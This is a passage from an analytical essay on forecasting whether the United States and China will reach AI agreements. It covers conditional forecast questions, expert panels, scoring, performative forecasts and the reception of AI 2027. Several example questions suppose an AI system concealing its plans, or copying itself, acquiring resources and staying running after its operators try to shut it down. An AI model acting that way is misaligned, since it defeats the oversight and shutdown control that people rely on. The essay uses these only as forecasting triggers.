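McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. The ratings for the 2030 questions were also unstable. The correlation between the one-minute ratings and the longer ones made two months later was only 0.03, although it was very high for questions with later dates. One person's rating of a question about AI locking people out of bank accounts, voting or travel rose from 1.8% to 25% of the maximum, which largely explains why that question ranked first for 2030.

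A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after this kind of warning shot, when it might also prompt governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have doubted that this harm would lead to a useful response. This matters for treaties because an incident can both be evidence that AI is dangerous and give states a reason to act, and a forecast of extinction combines the two effects.

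#### The branches about treaties

One interviewed expert predicted a major AI disaster that would lead to strong coordination between the United States, China and others. But the question the researchers wrote from this prediction is only about whether an intergovernmental body on AI standards will exist by 2050, with both countries as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand extreme risks. Because the question leaves out the disaster, a yes would not be evidence that disasters produce agreements.

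Another question treated low US–China cooperation as a warning sign. It required a fall in joint research and one of three other signs, such as American AI treaties with other countries but none with China. The longer survey included neither of these questions.

The top-scoring question has a related flaw for this purpose. It combines a million deaths with a weak response, so a forecast on it doesn't show how likely a weak response would be if the deaths occurred. Making the deaths the condition and the response the outcome would turn it into a question about agreements. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers the public four conditional pairs from the project, but all four have human extinction as their outcome.

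### What people who disagree about AI risk expect from states

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated one another for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

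The two groups' forecasts about international agreements differed by less than a factor of two, although their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 100. The worried group gave a 5% chance to an enforced international pause of at least six months by 2030, and the sceptics gave 3%. For a well-funded intergovernmental body on AI safety that included the United States and China, the figures were 25% and 15%. These were ten-minute forecasts from 2023, so they are poor estimates for today, but they suggest that persuading people of the danger wouldn't necessarily make them expect a treaty.

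The same participants' answers also show how easily conditional forecasts change. In a ten-minute exercise, the worried group put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When they spent about an hour on a version of that question, they put the risk at 17%, which was below their forecast without the disasters. Either more thought or different wording reversed the effect of the disasters on their forecast.

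### What counts as an incident

The harm thresholds in the *Conditional Trees* questions range from $10,000 of damage, caused by an AI system that concealed its plans, to a million deaths. A low threshold is useless as a condition because it will almost certainly be met. If the threshold is very high, the harm will almost certainly not occur, and the forecast of what would follow it, which is the important one, will be annulled. One question uses a threshold that seems reasonable for a treaty question. It requires 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage within a year, and excludes harm that later analyses attribute entirely to human error or malice.

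States may hide an incident or dispute its cause. In 1986, Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months after the accident, states signed the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI failure inside a military network might leave no trace that other countries could detect. Requiring the government concerned to confirm the incident would make the question easy to settle, but it would bring back the problem in the table, because the condition would partly measure how open the government is.

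It's better to separate the harm from a government's admission of it. Evidence from hospitals, insurers and company accounts can often establish deaths and losses without the government's help, which leaves AI's role as the main dispute. A panel of judges could settle that, much like the "resolution council" that *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes for questions with no other source. The panel should use only public evidence, and later revelations shouldn't reopen the question. The condition then covers only incidents that outsiders could establish in time, but this is probably closer to what could influence other governments.

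Questions about what states say or do need a rule about who speaks for them. *AI Warning Signs* is a small play-money market on whether any country will threaten or commit aggression over another's AI progress before 2030, and it stood at 59%. Its definition of aggression comes from a UN General Assembly resolution. Threats count if they come from heads of state, senior ministers or military leaders, but not from junior diplomats, and the country must explicitly give AI as the reason. This last requirement prevents arguments about motives, but it excludes cases where a state attacks a data centre and gives some other reason.

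### Two questions ready for use

The incident question uses a high rung of the ladder as its outcome because the most common explanation of how states might reach that rung is a disaster.

> **Condition:** Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the actions of an AI system cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage within 12 months, and the harm would not have happened without AI. Harm that a person deliberately used AI to cause does not count. Three judges, named before forecasting opens, rule by 31 March 2029 on public evidence. The condition is met if at least two of them agree that the incident happened, even if no government confirms it or a government denies it. **Outcome:** By 31 December 2030, will the United States and China both sign an agreement, binding under international law, that limits which AI models developers may train? An agreement they both sign before any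 qualifying incident counts in the "no incident" branch.

The rule about timing stops a treaty signed in 2027 from counting as a response to an incident in 2028.

A capability question needs a trigger that won't be out of date within months. One of the trees defined human-level AI partly by an average score of 90% on a broad multiple-choice test. The largest GPT-3 model had scored 43.9% on that test. Leading models have since passed 90%, and no treaty followed. A finding about a dangerous behaviour is more likely to get a government's attention than a test score is.

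This question applies if, during 2027, METR or the UK AI Security Institute publishes a finding that one AI model, without human help, copied itself to another computer, obtained money or computing power, and kept running for 72 hours after its operators tried to shut it down. Tests on simulated networks count. By 31 December 2029, will the US and Chinese governments both publish a commitment to notify each other before training runs above a stated amount of computing power?

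The outcome is a lower rung because a laboratory finding with no victims seems less likely to produce a treaty. Before opening the question, its writer should ask both evaluators whether any existing result already meets the condition. The evaluators need access to the models, so a finding may be more likely when companies and governments are cooperative. In that case, the gap between the branches would again overstate the finding's own effect.

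## Expert panels and the record of AI forecasters

Anyone with an account can answer Metaculus's questions about a US–China treaty, but only a couple of dozen people have. Organisers of an expert panel choose the participants, then put the same questions to all of them. This solves the problem of low participation, but the results depend on whom the organisers chose.

### How panels work

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute sends a monthly survey to 339 experts, a group of superforecasters and members of the public. It looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The experts didn't have to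 show that their past predictions were accurate, but the superforecasters did, and most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

A forecast on an open site can change because different people take part, which may be part of why Metaculus's treaty forecast fell in 2025. A panel can avoid this by surveying the same people each time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute compared two sets of ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given nine months apart by the same 264 experts and superforecasters. They used a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

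Other panels add discussion. In the Delphi method, participants see each other's answers anonymously and revise their own over several rounds. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk took 169 forecasters through four stages in four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Extra rounds don't fix a badly chosen panel, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, question wording, and anchoring on numbers respondents have just seen among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

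Market traders profit only if they are right, and they may wait years to collect. Panel organisers can instead pay people for their time, which makes it practical to ask about 2040 but gives participants less reason to be careful. LEAP panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he made rushed forecasts for it.

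### What panellists expect from governments

In May and June 2026, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

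On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panellist who predicted that Washington would act against a leading model would have received no credit, despite being right about the politics.

The question is also about domestic regulation, and China isn't on the list. A government can block a release without an international agreement, so the 50% figure doesn't indicate how likely a treaty is. LEAP has also run a wave on security and geopolitics, which is a better source of forecasts about relations between states.

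The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked more than 350 foreign-policy experts about international AI agreements. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median rating for how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 was 29 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 2026). They considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026).

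That is a ranking of routes, and experts could agree on it while thinking every route very unlikely. The 29 isn't a probability either, so nobody can score it in 2035. The council's two accounts also differ on accidents. In the summary, more than 70% of respondents call a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70% think an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is a much weaker claim.

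### A project on confidence-building measures

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, worked with Metaculus to estimate whether possible confidence-building measures between nuclear powers would succeed, starting with the United States and China. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) published the first results in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. The institute's staff imagined worst-case scenarios and identified trends that would lead to them. The two organisations turned these into questions, and Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who come from the top 2% of its users, answered them with help from nuclear and policy specialists.

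| Event before 2028 | Median forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| The US uses a neural network in nuclear command systems, and this is public by 2038 | 20% |
| US–China air or naval incident with military casualties | 19% |
| China uses a neural network in nuclear command systems, and this is public by 2038 | 15% |
| Chinese nuclear test | 8% |
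| China drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |

The forecasts describe the dangers that confidence-building measures would address. They don't show whether the two governments would agree to a hotline or whether one would help.

The forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to put neural networks into its nuclear command systems, but the table gives the United States the higher probability. One forecaster's calculation shows why. The forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing it and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, which makes 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, or about 10%. The published numbers therefore depend partly on how likely each country is to keep the deployment secret. A question about whether China was complying with an AI agreement would have the same problem.

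Most of these forecasts cannot be scored yet because their deadlines fall at the start of 2028. The two governments have since taken steps of the kind the project was about. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the AI incident channel followed in September 2026. The 2022 forecasts covered neither step, so neither can be used to score them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests using forecasts to judge how well risk-reduction measures would work, which would require conditional questions.

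### Brier scores, and why one question settles so little

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a naval incident a 20% chance scores 0.2², or 0.04, if none happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if one does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

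*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains that forecasters need two skills to score well, calibration and resolution. Calibration means events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Resolution means they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If 3% of proposed treaties succeed, a forecaster who answered 3% every time would have perfect calibration but no resolution.

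Now suppose that one forecaster gives a treaty a 1% chance this year and another gives it 5%.

| Forecast | Score if no treaty | Score if treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

If there is no treaty, the first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.0024, because both forecasters expected that outcome, the first at 99% and the second at 95%. The outcome is 1.04 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so someone who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should then favour the first by 51 to 49. It would take 73 independent questions, all resolving no, to favour the first by 20 to 1, and a single yes would cancel about 39 of them. Treaty questions also aren't independent, since most depend on the same two governments.

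When the 2025 row of its US–China treaty question resolved no, Metaculus gave the community forecast a peer score of 1.0. Peer scores compare a forecast with those of other users, so a score this small suggests that almost everyone had given the same answer.

### Forecasters expected too little of AI

Questions about AI capabilities settle more quickly and produce more varied results. Todd's review covers 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines figures from Todd, Murphy and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

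| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (median LEAP expert) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
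| Cybench, a test of hacking skill (Epoch AI's respondents) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI's respondents) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |

The last row shows that forecasters were sometimes right, at least over a single year. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were correct. But most of the forecasters' errors were in the same direction.

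Todd blames some of the errors on uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts were often midway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

### Would the same people be wrong about treaties?

The evidence on political forecasts about AI is much thinner than the evidence for this bias, but it points the other way, so it does not support raising forecasts of agreements as well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs. The scenario also included a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither happened as described. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, China centralises its AI labs by mid-2026, but in reality they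 still compete independently.

In these examples, technology changed about as fast as expected, while politics and culture changed less than expected. Nardo argues that people can forecast AI capabilities by extrapolating a trend, but have no similar trend for predicting whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. Two scenarios with an author in common are a small sample, and Nardo chose which claims to discuss. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimate the prospects for diplomacy.

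Errors in forecasting technology can indirectly affect a treaty forecast. Suppose that states will not consider a limit on AI until some capability arrives, and that an agreement then has a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who expects the capability at the end of 2030 should put the chance of an agreement by the end of 2035 at 9.6%. If the capability arrives at the end of 2027 instead, the chance is 14.9%. The change is modest for a three-year error, and the calculation assumes that faster progress doesn't make governments less willing to negotiate. Some LEAP panellists argued that faster progress leaves less time for policy to adapt.

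### Few scored forecasts of AI policy

Forecasting platforms host questions about policy and diplomacy. In October 2025, 100 forecasters gave a 35% chance that US–China engagement on reducing nuclear risk would increase that year, according to Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025). On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025), the consensus probability that the US would expand its controls on AI exports in 2025 fell from 47% in August to 10% in December. The field seems to lack a large set of such forecasts, scored together, that would show whether anyone forecasts these questions well.

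An earlier two-day workshop of Metaculus Pro Forecasters and subject experts concluded that meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, though more likely if an incident happened first. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes how in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models, and Trump signed an order for a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to new models. The suspension looks meaningful, since it cut foreign users off from a company's products. Whether the workshop was wrong depends on how it defined "meaningful" and what probability it meant by "unlikely", since a 5% forecast would look bad now but a 30% forecast would not.

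AI systems could help build a proper record, because they can answer thousands of small questions cheaply. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that, earlier in the year, many LEAP panellists thought AI did well where data was plentiful and worse on geopolitics. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

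### Diplomats or AI experts?

AI researchers can judge how dangerous a model is, but they have no special insight into whether the US Senate would ratify a treaty, or whether a Chinese vice premier who handles trade has the authority to make promises about AI. A former negotiator would know how much to read into a one-word difference between two official statements. On this view, a panel of mostly technical experts is wrong for questions about agreements. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, but their early surveys were mainly about AI's progress and effects, where diplomatic knowledge wouldn't help much.

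Political specialists have a poor record at forecasting politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting their predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that experts often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends will continue, and that specialists did little better than well-informed outsiders.

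Specialists did better in a later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some of them covering 25 years. They beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The spread of nuclear weapons is probably the closer comparison to AI agreements, because it also depends on technical capacity and on what rivals are doing. But the study did not test predictions of which states would agree to give up nuclear weapons.

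Forecasters and specialists can also disagree substantially about AI policy. In a workshop described in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, participants estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build the first AI system above a certain level of capability, assuming an American developer built it by 2035. Forecasters gave an average of 28% and subject experts 40%, and it is too early to tell which group was closer.

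The quickest way to compare diplomats with AI experts would be to give both groups the same short-term questions, such as whether a summit communiqué will mention AI or whether a dialogue will meet on schedule. The most useful questions are those where one group's forecast is below 50% and the other's is above it. If one group consistently said 40% and the other 60%, and one of them was right, the results of about 37 independent questions would on average favour the right group by 20 to 1. If the groups said 1% and 5%, and the 1% group was right, it would take about 120 questions.

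## How publishing a forecast can change the outcome

Panel organisers and betting sites publish their forecasts, and some of the people who read them can affect whether states reach an agreement. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the event more likely, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. It is self-defeating if publication makes the event less likely, as when drivers hear that a road will be busy and take another one.

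### A forecast that stays true

Let *p* be the published probability of a treaty, and *q* the true probability once people have reacted to it. The simplest model is a straight line:

*q* = *a* + *bp*

Here *a* is the chance of a treaty if forecasters publish 0%, and *b* is the strength and direction of the reaction. A published forecast stays true if *q* equals *p*, which gives:

*p* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

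Suppose *a* = 4% and *b* = 0.5, where *b* is positive because funders support negotiations that look promising. Publishing a forecast of 4% raises the true chance to 6%, and publishing 6% raises it to 7%. The forecast that remains accurate after publication is 4% / (1 − 0.5), or 8%.

Now suppose *b* is negative because a high forecast makes the treaty's supporters complacent, with *a* = 12% and *b* = −0.5. Publishing 12% lowers the true chance to 6%, and publishing 6% raises it to 9%. If the forecaster keeps publishing the new chance, the forecasts run 12%, 6%, 9%, 7.5% and so on, and converge on 12% / 1.5, which is again 8%.

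Repeated corrections converge only if *b* is between −1 and 1. With *a* = 20% and *b* = −1.5, a forecast of 8% would remain accurate after publication, but a forecaster who started at 10% would move to 5%, then 12.5%, then about 1%.

Nobody has measured *b* for AI treaties. It is probably close to zero for most questions on forecasting sites, because few officials seem to read them. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that more than ten years of well-calibrated forecasts on the site have had minimal impact on institutions. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 0.1, the forecast that stays true after publication is 5.6%, which is too close to 5% to matter. A widely read report or a price quoted in newspapers could have a larger effect.

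### Does such a forecast always exist?

Social scientists once worried that no public prediction about people could be reliably correct, because people would react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about elections the same year, argued that a correct public prediction is possible in principle. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. For a single probability, the idea can be shown on a graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the event's chance after publication on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 100%. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

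If the curve has a break, it may jump over the diagonal, leaving no forecast that matches the true chance once published. Suppose governments stop trying as soon as the published chance reaches 10%, so that the true chance is 15% for any forecast below 10% and 3% for any forecast of 10% or more. Every forecast below 10% is then too low, and every forecast of 10% or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct prediction can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

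In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where engineers often retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions are right about the outcomes that follow when people act on them, and they show when repeated retraining leads to such a model. The forecaster who went from 12% towards 8% was doing a simple version of this retraining.

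More recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data. This is consistent with the 10% threshold example because accuracy can be judged across many predictions together. A forecaster facing twelve such treaties could publish just under 10% for seven of them and exactly 10% for the other five, and on average 10% would succeed, but this doesn't help with a single treaty.

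Even a forecast that stays true after publication can be a bad one to publish. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case where the stable prediction has the largest average error of any. Scoring rules can also reward forecasters for publishing a false forecast. In the example with *a* = 4% and *b* = 0.5, a forecaster who publishes the correct 8% expects a Brier score of 0.074. Publishing 0% gives an expected score of 0.04, which is better because lower scores are better. It does so by cutting the chance of a treaty from 8% to 4%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that forecasters can gain points either by being more accurate or by making the world more predictable.

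Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which roughly means adapting predictions to the world, from steering, which means using predictions to change the world. Steering can be honest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness early enough to prevent it, which makes the prediction wrong.

### Paths from a number to a negotiation

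A low published probability may persuade diplomats and funders to spend their time and money on something else, which would make *b* positive. It could also spur on campaigners who think the public has been too relaxed. A high probability may attract governments that want a say in the final text, or encourage companies to train their largest models before a cap takes effect.

The evidence for the last path is weak. The expectation of a treaty is a poor explanation for the apparent rush of nuclear testing in 1961 and 1962, before the Partial Test Ban, because a treaty seemed unlikely for much of that time.

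There is more research on how polls affect opinion. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes a bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the leading candidate or the most popular policy. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute this effect to mental shortcuts and the opposite shift, towards a party that is behind, to concerns about fairness. Campaign supporters might react either way, but a diplomat working under instructions probably has less room to do so.

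#### Experiments with election forecasts

The most relevant experiments test whether forecasts change how much effort people make. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race in which a candidate they would like was ahead or behind. Some participants saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. A 55% share and an 87% chance described the same race, but people who saw the 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%. About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever version they saw, but saying so takes no effort and may not predict whether they would actually vote.

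A second experiment gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1, and the researchers told players that it improved their team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. They voted 3.4 percentage points less often when the chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and 6.9 points less often when it was 40 points away. The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the team was ahead or behind, and they detected no effect from the vote share.

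Real elections provide some support. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. Forecasts should have a smaller effect, though, because an exit poll is much stronger evidence about a result than a forecast made weeks earlier.

If the results carried over to treaties, a forecast near zero would discourage effort and raising it would help, but only slightly. At the rate in the second experiment, raising a published chance from 5% to 10% would increase participation by less than one percentage point. The comparison with voters also fits some people better than others. A volunteer or small donor resembles a voter, who is one of millions and may stay at home if the result looks settled. A leader who can overrule officials alone, as Reagan could on the Montreal Protocol, has little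 reason to think that one person's effort won't matter. Large funders may prefer neglected causes, in which case a low forecast could attract them.

### The reception of *AI 2027*

The best-documented case in AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a technology forecast that also covers politics. It describes how companies might automate AI research and build superhuman systems by the end of 2027. The scenario includes an arms race between the United States and China and has two endings, in one of which the leading developer slows down. The writers said their goal was accuracy and the scenario was not a recommendation. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they said they hoped these events wouldn't happen, so they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

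*AI 2027* reached the White House within weeks. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, and then Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the arms race with China, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and raised the question of whether China would pause too.

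Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, took the interview as encouragement to write essays, because someone like Vance might read them. That is hard to dispute, but Vance didn't commit to anything, and people who favour a pause have disagreed about whether his answer was a success or a failure for them. His answer shows that a forecast of danger can make a leader think about slowing down, but also about a rival who might not, which is a reason against slowing down.

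Members of Congress also voiced both concern about safety and determination to lead. At a House hearing on AI and China in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that members of both parties at the hearing were adamant that the United States must lead. It is difficult to credit *AI 2027* with either attitude, because before it came out the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, and lawmakers could have been reacting to them.

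By September 2026 the forecast was reaching policymakers more directly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee a roughly 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo also asked for domestic policies to make AI companies more transparent and have them use much less of their computing power for AI research. The team had set out its preferred international agreement separately in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The team openly presented this deal as what should happen, with the aim of steering the outcome.

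#### Did the updates change anything?

The team has revised its dates several times. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to take longer. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the dates slightly. If forecasts were driving policy, officials should have become less worried in January and more worried after April. Even if they did, this wouldn't show that the forecasts were the cause, because forecasters and officials both react to new models.

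The largest revision came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay its next training run was closer to what the forecasters wanted.

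The timing of Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that the forecast influenced it, because Anthropic didn't need the forecast to learn about its own models. The update's main evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). There is good evidence that a senior official read *AI 2027* and that senators heard from its lead writer, but no public evidence that it changed any government's position on an agreement.

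### When officials watch a market

If officials start to rely on a market price, other people gain a reason to change it. Suppose a treaty contract with four years to run has a true 1% chance of paying out, and a campaign group wants the treaty to look more likely. Buying 50,000 Yes shares at an average of 8 cents would cost $4,000. The shares would be worth $500 on average, so the group would expect to lose $3,500, which is less than many newspaper advertisements cost. If the contract settled soon, other traders would profit by selling to the group until the price fell, but with four years to wait, they would earn more from bonds.

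A forecaster can move a betting market's price without buying shares if traders copy the published forecast. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues show that the price of that outcome on PredictIt, a betting market, also rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose briefly. An official who checked both sites could easily have taken the error for two independent signs that Republicans would keep the House.

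Trading on inside knowledge is a different problem because it can make a price more accurate. An article in Asterisk notes that a story has to be quite large before it attracts enough traders, and concludes that markets are useful for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones. A market's price would not reflect secret treaty talks unless someone involved traded on them. Such trades would inform the public, but they could also reveal to the other side, before a government's negotiators had offered anything, that the government was willing to compromise.

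Officials can also influence the outcome they bet on. A negotiator who had bet against a treaty being signed by a certain date could profit by delaying the signing until the day after. Exchanges can ban insiders from trading, but a government should also ban its own negotiators from holding positions, since it knows who they are. Officials who consult market prices would do better to use an average over several weeks and ignore markets with little trading.

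### Reasons, delays and conditions

Publishing the reasons for a forecast lets readers dispute them as well as the number. A diplomat who learns that a 5% forecast depends mainly on the lack of reliable inspections can work on that problem. However, *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) doubts that the average reader would engage with a forecast's assumptions, because most want quick answers. Messing, who worked on the turnout experiments, has written that researchers don't know how accompanying explanations affect people's understanding. In the invented Senate race, participants still overestimated the leader's margin when they saw the vote share beside the chance of winning.

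Delaying a forecast's release can keep it from affecting the outcome at all if there is a clear moment after which nobody can act. For example, broadcasters can hold exit polls until voting ends. Treaty negotiations have no such moment, and a forecast released after the signing is no use to anyone planning for it. Forecasters could still keep a forecast private during a delicate week of talks, with a dated record so that others can score it later. Sharing it only with the negotiators in the meantime would protect the talks from public reaction, but it may still influence the people with the most control over the outcome.

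The most useful remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the response. A panel might give a treaty a 4% chance if governments don't fund inspection research by a certain date and a 9% chance if they do, instead of publishing a single forecast of 7%. Readers can then see where effort might help, although part of the gap may arise because governments willing to fund the research would already be more likely to agree to a treaty.

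However, conditions are easily left out when a forecast is summarized. Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown, but their title omitted this and said the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all". 凤凰网 included the assumption in its article but not in its headline. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If companies do slow down and the predicted AI doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong or people acted on it in time.

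## Crisis games and tabletop exercises

A conditional forecast can give the chance of an agreement after an AI disaster, but it doesn't show what officials would do in the days that follow. Organisers of tabletop exercises try to find out by having people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. These games have produced plausible ideas about what governments would want from each other, but very little evidence about how often they would agree.

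### How an exercise runs

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which RAND calls "Day After". Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. The game lasts two hours and is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics have barely changed.

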